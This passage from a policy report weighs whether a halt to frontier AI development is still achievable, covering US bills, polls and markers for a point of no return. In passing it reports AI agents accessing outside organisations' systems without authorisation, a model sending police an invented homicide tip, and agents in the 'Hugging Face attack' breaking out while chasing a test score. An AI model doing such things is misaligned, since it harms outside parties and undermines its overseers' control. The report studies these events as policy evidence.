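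Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists several other cases. Anthropic's Claude models accessed the systems of three outside organisations between April and July. A Google Gemini model broke into three companies in May, and an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government statistics site in June. In July an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a tip it had invented about a homicide. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

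These are the main American responses:

| Date in 2026 | Response | Position at the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | A bill to let the government shut down dangerous AI systems | In committee |
| September | A Senate inquiry into OpenAI; confirmation of a federal inquiry into several AI companies | No new limits on training |
| 23 September | A bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development | In committee |
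| 29 September | The White House accord | Voluntary |
| 17 November | California's complaint against OpenAI | Before the courts |
| 19 November | A House caucus on AI safety | 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans |

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that a week earlier he had told the United Nations that his government would "encourage" AI, "not rein it in". The United States and China set up their incident channel in late September.

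Some measures that look like responses began earlier. Axios reports that the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI companies was under way before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and California and New York passed their frontier AI safety laws in 2025. The lawsuits are more clearly a reaction. California is one of a dozen states suing OpenAI, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, and its complaint cites the July attack. These suits could make carelessness more expensive, but California is seeking penalties for past damage, not a ban on training.

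By the end of November, no government had ordered a halt.

### Bills waiting for the next disaster

The first bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, came two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. It would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so the bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it.

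The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of a June draft, would go further by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend the development of a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", or even its use inside the company, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to stop development without waiting for an emergency. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. By Epoch AI's estimates, the threshold would cover models like GPT-5. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*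 (2026) reported in September that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress.

Democrats won both chambers in November, but new AI legislation is still unlikely. The party will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto in full chambers would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) adds that Democrats disagree about how to regulate AI, and that Trump keeps his veto until January 2029.

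Congress now has several written proposals for stopping AI development, including one that would pause it nationwide. The incidents of 2026 may have mattered most by adding to the supply of what Kingdon calls solutions. If a worse accident happened in 2027, advocates could offer politicians a finished bill. But none of these bills would bind China, and no comparable treaty text has government backing.

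### Was the harm too small for a fair test?

People who expect a disaster to make a halt possible can reasonably say that 2026 hasn't tested their view. Nobody is known to have died, and most people noticed no effect on their own lives. The failure to get a halt after a computer break-in is poor evidence about what would happen after thousands of deaths.

The Three Mile Island accident caused no confirmed deaths but still stopped new reactor licences for a year, so the amount of harm can't fully explain why some disasters lead to a halt. In 1979 the United States had a regulator with the power to stop licensing, and it has no equivalent for frontier AI. The Cuban missile crisis also did little physical harm, but the two people who could order a nuclear war experienced it personally, and no AI incident has yet frightened Trump and Xi in the same way.

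It is also too early to call the response a failure. The treaties in the earlier table took five to nine months, and the Oil Pollution Act took 17 months. By the end of November, about four months had passed since the Hugging Face attack.

The political activity that did follow had several causes. The House caucus cites the Hugging Face attack (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). But negotiators of a separate Senate safety bill were responding largely to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). The midterm elections and anger about data centres also pushed politicians to act. It is unclear how much of this would have happened without the attack.

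If DeLeo and colleagues are right that windows usually open after repeated experience, the many small accidents in 2026 may still have prepared people to react strongly to the next one. But people could equally have learned from them that AI agents sometimes misbehave and that companies fix the problem.

### Common fear, or a faster race

The best theoretical argument that a disaster could restore the option to halt comes from the two-by-two games near the start of this report. The race was a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of catastrophe was 5%, and a stag hunt when it was 20%. If a disaster convinced both governments that the true risk was 20%, each would prefer to halt as long as it thought the other was at least 44% likely to halt too.

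A disaster could restore the option to halt only if it changed both governments' minds. If it frightens only one of them, the other still does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The frightened government expects this, so it does better by racing too.

Tan expects a warning shot to do little by itself, because of the cancellation effect in his model. The warning shot would even speed up the race if each player thought its own AI was safer than its rival's. In the earlier example, if a disaster convinced such a player that the loss from ruin would be 1,000 instead of 100, the value of winning the race would rise from 10 to 100.

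As before, this depends on Tan's assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. But governments could plausibly reason this way after a disaster that started in a rival's laboratory. American officials could easily conclude from a Chinese accident that China shouldn't be the first to build more powerful systems, and Chinese officials could conclude the same from an American one. Tan thinks a disaster would help only if it was severe enough to make governments impose liability on developers or share the winner's profits.

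### Would people know that AI was to blame?

Forum writers disagree about how much to rely on warning shots. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that partial failures have become more likely than early AI safety researchers expected. Current systems are very good at some things and bad at others, so one might attempt something dangerous and fail visibly. Governments usually respond more easily to a demonstrated failure than to a forecast, so the post recommends planning the response in advance. Two readers later commented that the Hugging Face attack was the kind of event the post had described.

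*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* argues that catching a capable model in an unmistakable attempt to escape would be warning enough, even without a disaster. The Hugging Face attack came fairly close, but the agents seem to have been trying to do well on a test, which is a less alarming explanation. So people who already worried about misaligned AI took the attack as confirmation, while others blamed a badly designed test.

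Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks this sort of confusion is typical. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Elmore imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. Hospitals would notice the deaths separately and blame power cuts or faulty software. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have lost interest, and some people wouldn't believe the finding. Elmore concludes that an event works as a warning only for people who already understand what it would mean and what to do next.

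Some replies to Elmore defend a more modest version of the idea. They accept that a disaster won't replace persuasion, but argue that political change often comes in bursts, so advocates should finish their proposals and build relationships with officials before the next one. The treaties after Chernobyl and the missile crisis support this advice, since negotiators with a prepared text moved quickly.

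*Warning shots for AI existential risk* tests several possible disasters against criteria that include whether people would blame AI and whether they would turn against its development. An AI-assisted pandemic does badly on both. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a pathogen might carry no sign that AI had helped to design it. Governments would probably also use AI to develop treatments, which would give them a reason to speed up AI development.

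A cyberattack on power or water supplies would be easier to connect to AI, but companies would argue that the best defence was more AI. Officials could also treat either disaster as misuse and pursue the criminals or foreign government responsible rather than the developers. The post concludes that a warning shot may never produce an adequate response. It supports an immediate halt, which could bias it against waiting, but its argument about attribution doesn't depend on support for a halt.

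*Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence that turned against people wouldn't leave them a chance to respond, so any survivable disaster would almost certainly come from a much weaker system. Officials might then fix that system's particular fault and assume they had dealt with the danger.

### If the disaster comes too late

Even a disaster that everyone understood might come after a halt had become unenforceable. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to eight months, and the treaties that followed Chernobyl and the Cuban missile crisis took five to nine months. If a closed model caused a disaster and governments responded at the same speed, someone might already have published a model with similar abilities. Governments could still stop companies from building more capable models, but they couldn't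 withdraw the one already published.

Enforcement takes time to prepare as well. A chip register would take less than a year to set up, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that most verification methods need years of research first. A frightened government could pay for faster work and accept more intrusive inspections. These measures would help while the hardware was still easy to find, but much less if a dangerous model needed only a small, hidden cluster. A severe pandemic could also leave governments too busy to regulate AI while developers carried on almost as before.

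### When a disaster would help

A disaster would be most likely to restore the option to halt under these conditions:

1. **Investigators can quickly prove what AI did.** House Democratic committee leaders have asked five companies to report serious incidents to Congress within 48 hours, according to the National Law Review, but a request has no penalties. Chinese officials would also need evidence they could check for themselves.
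2. **Both governments think their own systems could do the same.** An accident that seems to reveal a rival's incompetence is more likely to speed up the race.
3. **Somebody already has the power to stop training.** The FRONTIER Act would give an American official that power. China already has a general emergency-response system, which its AI standards body has begun to adapt for AI, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes.
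4. **The two sides have agreed what counts as an emergency.** *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) found no earlier work that had tested such criteria against real incidents.
5. **Inspectors can still find the hardware that a dangerous model would need.** No amount of political will can replace this condition.

Governments could meet the third and fourth conditions before anything goes wrong, and a chip register would help with the fifth. The first two depend partly on luck. An accident in which American and Chinese systems both failed, with clear records and few deaths, would do far more to restore the option to halt than a larger disaster that each country could blame on the other.

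## What polls and simulation exercises show about support for a halt

Whether a disaster leads to a halt depends partly on how many people already want a halt. In polls from 2025 and 2026, most Americans want AI development to slow down, but far fewer want it to stop. Their answers depend heavily on the options pollsters offer, and hardly anyone votes mainly on AI.

### The same ban, with 63% support and with 21%

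The AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that advocates caution in AI development, polled 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026, using online panels that people choose to join. The margin of error was 4.2 points. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of the questions. One option was a ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's "for the time being", until research had proved that such systems would be safe. This is close to a halt, though only within one country. Another option would require companies to build in safeguards against extreme risks, and a third was no regulation of AI developers at all. Voters had to choose between two options at a time:

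| Choice offered | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% | 19% |
| Ban or mandatory safeguards | Ban 21%, safeguards 66% | 13% |
| Mandatory safeguards or no regulation | Safeguards 78%, no regulation 8% | 14% |

Support for the ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed. Many of the initial supporters evidently wanted some protection from AI and chose the ban because it was the only protection offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the result similarly.

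But the wording also made the safeguards sound more reliable than they are. It described them as preventing AI from evading human control, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. A voter who assumed they would work had little reason to prefer a ban. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. If no company can show this, the condition amounts to a ban on such systems. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, so 82% is probably too high, but a halt may be more popular when presented as a condition for going ahead than as a prohibition.

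The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter and campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, got a similar answer from 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. Its *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) reports that just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. On superhuman AI, 30% said nobody should ever develop it and 34% said developers should first confirm that it is safe and controllable, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. So more than half of the people who wanted to hold back superhuman AI would accept it once developers had confirmed this.

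### Slowing down is more popular than stopping

Both of those sponsors want stricter rules, but polls by news organisations, which have less of a stake in the answer, also find majorities for caution. The Associated Press-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) found that about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, so the idea was already familiar to most respondents. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* covers an earlier poll whose question mentioned China.

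| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Same | Is it more important to develop AI safely or to stay ahead of the world? | 73% safely, 23% stay ahead |
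| AP-NORC, published October 2026 | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, 27% about right |

These questions are easy to agree with. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be worried about losing their job and have no opinion about training runs, and few people would say they oppose developing AI safely.

Few people choose stopping AI when a poll offers it as a separate option. A CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults in September 2026 found that very few wanted to stop AI completely. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and people also hoped for medical and scientific discoveries. However, "stopping AI" could mean withdrawing the tools people already use, which a halt to frontier development wouldn't do.

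### What mentioning China does

The most direct test of how mentioning China affects opinion is an older survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, which asked the same question twice. At first, 19% of Americans wanted policies that would let the country develop AI as quickly as possible. After the survey asked them to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, the share rose to 33%, but two thirds still didn't choose the fastest option.

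In polls, voters even seem willing to fall behind China for the sake of AI safety. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports on a Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if this might give China the lead, and more Republicans supported regulation on those terms than opposed it. A year earlier, the company had also found majorities for keeping America's lead and for slowing China down. Voters apparently want both safety and the lead, but most choose safety if they can't have both.

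Surveys differ on how much Americans value leading in AI. RAND, an American research organisation, surveyed 2,000 people and found that a majority saw U.S. leadership in AI as crucial (*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*). But in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which surveyed 3,488 adults in June, only 43% called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead. The figure was 26% among people under 30 and 56% among those aged 65 and over.

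Pew also found that 36% of Americans think China is ahead in developing AI, while only 12% think the United States is. Measurements put the United States ahead by several months. Believing that China leads could make Americans more afraid of stopping alone, but it could also make a joint halt more attractive, because China would have to stop too.

The relevant measure for lock-in is support for a joint halt, and the closest poll questions give mixed results. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans opposed it. The AI Policy Institute found 55% support and 26% opposition for shared international safety standards, even though the question included a warning that China might carry on without restrictions.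 But 74% of respondents to the America's New Majority Project survey didn't trust China's Communist Party to comply with limits on AI. A poll about a halt with inspections in both the United States and China would be more informative than any of these.

There is much less evidence about opinion in China. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, reports that Chinese students in one survey ranked misaligned AI as the least likely of several causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. They leaned towards thinking that safe AI needs cooperation between the United States and China, though about 26% thought AI would be safe regardless. Students are a poor sample of the Chinese public, and Xi Jinping does not have to win a popular election.

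### How little AI affects people's votes

Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked voters to name the biggest issue facing the country. 1% chose AI and 29% chose the cost of living. Another 3% put AI second. In a September poll by The New York Times and Siena University, under 1% said AI or data centres would matter most to their vote, according to Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026).

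Concern may be rising from this low base. Boudreau (2026) reports in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* that 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority in September, more than double the share in December. Naming AI as a priority is a much lower bar than naming it as the biggest issue, so this result doesn't contradict the other polls.

A third of Americans told an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll that the growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. But only 1% of voters call AI the country's biggest problem, which suggests that not everyone in that third meant their answer as a practical forecast. Some probably think the danger is distant, and others may see no candidate who would do anything about it. Some could also be resigned to it, since most people in the Future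 of Life Institute survey expected somebody to build superhuman AI anyway.

Because AI is a low priority for voters, politicians can ignore it at little political risk, while the companies that would lose from a halt care intensely about the issue. But the low priority also leaves politicians room to change position. In the Times/Siena poll, 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more, so neither party had much of a lead to protect.

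### Why people oppose data centres

Times/Siena pollsters surveyed 1,503 likely voters between 8 and 13 September 2026 and asked whether they supported or opposed building data centres "to support artificial intelligence, also known as AI, technology in the U.S." According to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026), 61% were opposed and 34% in favour. The poll included no questions about AI safety.

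According to Infobae, 56% of the opponents preferred limits on construction to a complete ban. TechRadar gives both that figure and the 38% support for a ban as shares of all voters. If Infobae is right, the 38% is also a share of opponents, and only about 23% of all voters wanted a complete ban.

Opposition to data centres is weak evidence of support for a halt because people mostly object for other reasons. In the Times/Siena poll, almost a third of opponents cited the environment, and 18% expressed a general distrust of AI. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports 55% opposition when the question mentioned AI and 51% when it described data centres only as places that store and process information.

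The speed of the change is more relevant to lock-in. In Change Research's polling, voter support for building data centres fell from 65% in March 2025 to 36% in April 2026, while opposition rose from 14% to 53%. Opinion shifted this much even as the industry was spending record amounts. Local campaigns have blocked some projects, and Senator Sanders claims that 46 of 47 communities that voted on the issue chose a moratorium or limits, according to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*. These campaigns had a nearby project to oppose and a council that could reject it, which people don't have with frontier training runs.

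### The bill to pause development

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Sanders and Representative Casar, is the main attempt to turn public concern into a national pause. Its penalties include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and forced dissolution for companies (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop other countries from building superintelligence.

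Some current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill, the Los Angeles Times reports. One of them, Swante Scholz, thinks the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Casar tried to reassure AI users that "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT" (Scripps News, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Few people want to stop AI completely, so the distinction between banning superintelligence and banning existing AI tools could matter a great deal to the bill's popularity.

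Both sponsors of the Sanders bill are on the left, while the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, which let the government intervene in dangerous systems without pausing the whole field, have sponsors from both parties. Opinion in Congress therefore roughly matches the results of the AI Policy Institute's poll, with wide support for safeguards and minority support for an immediate ban. The Sanders bill combines the two, however, since its pause would last only until safety rules were in force.

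On 2 December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech. He plans to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress begins in January, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). He cited polls showing that 70% of Americans oppose data centres in their communities and 81% think Congress is doing too little to regulate AI. Both figures strengthen the case for regulation, but neither measures support for a pause. Sanders has also proposed a moratorium on data centres with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, as The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* notes.

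### Rehearsing the race

Even a perfect poll of voters would not show what leaders, who negotiate treaties, might do under pressure. Simulation exercises put people in the leaders' place to explore this. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) describes a game in which players represent four or more governments or technology companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Baidu. The players face conditions resembling a race to advanced AI and explore how the future might unfold. The paper draws lessons from the game's facilitators, including how their own views of AI strategy have changed.

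The game has at least four players, which is an advantage over Gan's model, in which two countries only have to watch each other. Each player has to consider whether a deal with one rival would let another get ahead, and companies and governments can want different things. Players can also invent compromises that a modeller didn't think of.

But the game starts in something like a race, so it can't test whether racing was avoidable. The rules also affect how often players cooperate. A halt is difficult if the organisers give the first player to build superintelligence a decisive victory and provide no way to inspect rivals. Players know that nobody will die if they lose control of their AI, which makes it easier to take risks. They also have no voters, shareholders or generals to answer to, which makes it easier to compromise. These effects work in opposite directions, so a count of games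 that ended in cooperation would be weak evidence about the odds of a real agreement.

Comparing games run under different conditions would provide better evidence. Organisers could run the same scenario many times, giving only half the groups a reliable system of inspections, and see which groups agreed to halt more often. They could also simulate an accident, in one rival's laboratory in half the games and in both rivals' laboratories in the rest. If players cooperated mainly after an accident that affected both sides, that would support the argument that a warning shot has to frighten both governments. The difference between groups could be informative even if every group were less cautious than real leaders would be.

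### Has the will gone, or has nobody organised it?

American polls show people's desire to restrain AI growing as they come to depend on it. That desire should be weakening if Alfour's soft point of no return had already arrived. Boudreau reports that most Americans now use AI at least once a day, yet their opinion of it worsened sharply between December 2025 and September 2026. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally, but 57% said it was bad for society.

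This evidence is much more consistent with political will that nobody has organised than with a lasting loss of will. The majority in favour of slowing AI development includes many Republicans and persists in most polls that mention China. But it lacks a single demand, a party that has taken up its cause, and voters who would punish politicians for ignoring the issue. Campaigners against data centres had clearer targets and have already won local votes.

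Only about a fifth of voters prefer even a temporary ban when they can choose mandatory safeguards instead, so the polls don't show majority support for an indefinite halt. Respondents also give up nothing by telling a pollster that safety matters more than beating China. Support could shrink if a halt lowered people's pensions or if China seemed to be cheating. It could grow if mandatory safeguards failed publicly, because many of the voters who now prefer safeguards chose the ban when the only alternative was no regulation.

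## Proposed markers for when a halt stops being achievable

Polls can measure whether people want a halt, but testing the lock-in claim also requires a way to tell when a halt is no longer achievable, even if people want one. Writers on AI risk have proposed several signs of this. Only one includes a precise number, which comes from an illustrative example.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) recommends that governments "preserve the option to halt" by building an Off Switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide. It says that building one would probably take months or more, even after leaders had decided to do so. The deadline for starting work is therefore earlier than the last date on which a finished Off Switch would still be effective, and a useful marker has to give warning of the earlier date.

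| Marker | Who proposes it | How it would remove the option | Evidence today | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous training fits on hardware too small to monitor | Published by Scher and colleagues | Inspectors can't find the chips | Rough estimates of how fast training gets cheaper | Better detection, but known methods stay known |
| Catch-up time is too short to detect and answer a breakout | Published by Gan | Cheating pays | Estimates of about 6 and 12 months | Cheaper monitoring, tighter secrecy, less computing power |
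| AI does most AI research | Published by Scher and colleagues | Better algorithms make up for limits on hardware | Mostly companies' own figures | Limits on how people use closed models |
| Armed forces or essential services depend on frontier AI | Published by Alfour for switching AI off; inferred for a halt | Leaders refuse to give it up | Spending and contracts | Backups and continued access to existing models |
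| Governments lose their independence from the industry | Published by Alfour | Nobody in power is free to order a halt | No agreed measure | Elections, courts, a financial crash |
| Open-weight models pass a dangerous capability | Inferred from Barnett and Scher | Too many developers can build on them | The lag behind closed models | Nothing, for models already published |

### Hardware, catch-up time and open weights

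The hardware marker comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Nobody knows how close it is, because nobody knows the smallest cluster that could train a dangerous model or the smallest one that inspectors could find.

The draft treaty also mentions early signs that developers can improve models by using more computing power on each answer rather than on training. If this continues, the size of a training run will become a poorer guide to what a model can do, and developers could pass the marker without anyone noticing.

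Only Gan's marker has a number. In the main example, countries can sustain a pause only if the response window is at least 6.89 months. But Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company might catch up after only about six months of an American pause. With a six-month window, the countries in Gan's example could not sustain a pause even on the first day. However, the six months may just be an estimate of the current lead, which Gan shows can be much shorter than the catch-up time. How to measure the American lead is one of the most important open questions that Barnett and Scher list.

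The leader might cheat too. Gan assumes the follower would then have 12 months to respond, and notes that the agreement could fail sooner if this window also shrinks as computing power grows. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt in other countries, the next closest developer would catch up within a couple of years.

In Gan's model, governments can lengthen a short catch-up time by slowing the follower's research or by keeping the leader's advances from reaching the follower.

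The open-weight marker is an inference because Barnett and Scher don't name a capability that would make a halt impossible. They argue that releasing models that can help with AI research would let more developers work at the frontier, making a coordinated pause harder. Other dangerous skills, such as designing pathogens, would not by themselves prevent a halt.

By one measure, open-weight models have fallen further behind. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. These scores come from people voting on which model's answers they prefer, so they don't measure dangerous skills. A wider gap also only postpones the marker, because open-weight models that trail by eight months instead of four still reach a given capability, just four months later.

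### How much AI research do AI systems do?

Automated research may be the most important marker to watch in 2026, because the companies report very rapid change:

| What the company reports | Caveat |
|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025 | Writing code is only part of research |
| Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings |
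| By September 2026 OpenAI had an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days | OpenAI did the measuring, and people still set its research priorities |

The code figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, though The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, gives a higher one. Anthropic published the 26% figure in September, and OpenAI announced its intern in *Research acceleration*. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

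Anthropic also cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the scale 15 months later. Research requires this skill, though it is very different from deciding what to investigate.

None of these figures shows directly how much faster research is going. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process you don't speed up limit how fast the whole can go. If AI did a share p of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go 1/(1 − p) times as fast:

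| Share of the work AI does | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

"Most AI research" is a poor threshold because going from 49% to 51% automation would make little difference, whereas going from 90% to 99% would make research another ten times faster. This calculation is crude because it assumes that automating a share of the work saves the same share of the time. It also ignores the help people get with the remaining work and the limits on computing power for experiments.

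METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, raises doubts about the evidence. It cites earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one in the report. METR also thinks Anthropic's argument overlooks the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. The review covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it doesn't assess the later figures.

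*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, finds that evidence on automated research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. It warns that people may be unable to detect an extreme intelligence explosion in advance, or to rule one out. Companies could help by reporting how much they spend on computing compared with staff, how their researchers use their time and how often AI systems try to evade oversight.

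Automation would force inspectors to control the use of existing models. Interviews and informants, which the draft treaty relies on, would also become less useful, because a secret project in which AI did most of the work would employ fewer people who might reveal it.

Scher and colleagues cite median forecasts from 2028 to 2033 for AI that can automate AI research. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall and sees itself on a path where AI makes research much more efficient but people still choose its direction. In another scenario, AI systems would improve themselves without human direction. As long as the models that do the research remain closed, a government can still order their owners to restrict them. Anthropic wants a verifiable way for laboratories in several countries to slow down or pause, so it evidently doesn't think its own figures rule that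 out.

### Dependence and capture

Spending figures are a weak measure of dependence on AI because they don't show how well customers would cope without it. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes how OpenAI and xAI stepped in after Anthropic refused some of the Pentagon's intended uses of its models. xAI agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems. This is some evidence that the Pentagon doesn't depend on a single supplier, but it also shows how much the Pentagon wants frontier AI, whoever supplies it.

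A halt would leave existing models in use, so the relevant test is whether a hospital, bank or military headquarters could manage for several years with the models it already has. An exercise that switched off all AI for a week would test a much harsher condition. Fear that an enemy would secretly build better models is a problem of trust rather than dependence.

Dependence may also arrive too late to be the deciding factor. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that it will take less than four years to get from AI that can do 90% of knowledge work to AI that clearly outthinks the most brilliant people in 90% of fields, and a 25% chance that it will take less than one. In most scenarios, he expects superhuman AI to arrive before businesses have finished adopting human-level AI. This counts somewhat against Alfour's view that the soft point will probably come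 before the hard one, although a few critical services could become dependent on AI long before the rest of the economy.

The loss of government independence is even harder to measure. *AI and Global Security* (2026), a Hoover Institution working paper, lists constraints on AI in the United States, including the limits of capital markets and the growing public backlash, and notes that regulation isn't among them. That could mean the industry has captured the government, or that the government sincerely believes regulation would be a mistake. A better test is whether a government ever imposes a costly restriction that the leading companies jointly oppose.

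Kokotajlo describes another way to lose independent judgment, without lobbying. AI that is good at persuasion but little else could make politics so tribal that no one could get governments to take AI risk seriously. Polls so far are evidence against this, since Americans' concern about AI has grown as they have used it more.

### Can political will disappear for good?

A reader of Alfour's essay objected that political will comes and goes, so governments' unwillingness to stop AI today isn't a point of no return if they might want to stop it in five years. The reader imagined Xi Jinping deciding that superintelligence had to be stopped and demanding negotiations under threat of nuclear war. The reader also suggested that mass unemployment could bring opponents of AI to power in a democracy, but admitted that an electoral cycle might be too slow.

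Alfour replied that he meant the industry could capture institutions so completely that nobody would have any independent will left to govern it, which would be more permanent than a government currently not wanting to regulate AI. He thinks some options are already gone. A single G20 country could once have made banning superintelligence its priority, and a Western country could have led a collective fight against the big technology companies, but he finds both almost inconceivable now. The reader thought both were still possible.

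Alfour's answer holds logically. Public opinion can recover from a bad year, but the recovery changes nothing if every institution that could turn it into law answers to the industry. Capturing just one of the two main governments would also be enough to block a joint halt. But it is hard to know when capture has happened. If the only evidence is that governments don't act, anyone who thinks they should act will see capture whenever they don't. Judging this requires independent signs, and the current ones, including bills from both American parties and a dozen states suing OpenAI, suggest that capture is far from complete.

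### Is there a single point at all?

A commenter in the review of Kokotajlo's 2020 post raises a different objection, comparing the problem to catching a falling ball. A 1 kg ball gains 9.8 metres per second of speed every second. If your net can stop it only while its momentum is below 49 kg·m/s, you have five seconds to catch it. A net twice as strong gives you ten. The point of no return depends on the net as well as the ball, so it makes no sense to ask for its date without specifying the net.

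How long a halt stays achievable also depends on how small a cluster inspectors can find. In the earlier calculation, a dangerous model needs 100,000 H100 chips at first, and the requirement falls threefold each year. A halt then stays enforceable for about four years if inspectors can find clusters of 1,000 chips, and about six if they can find clusters of 100, with the same AI progress in both cases.

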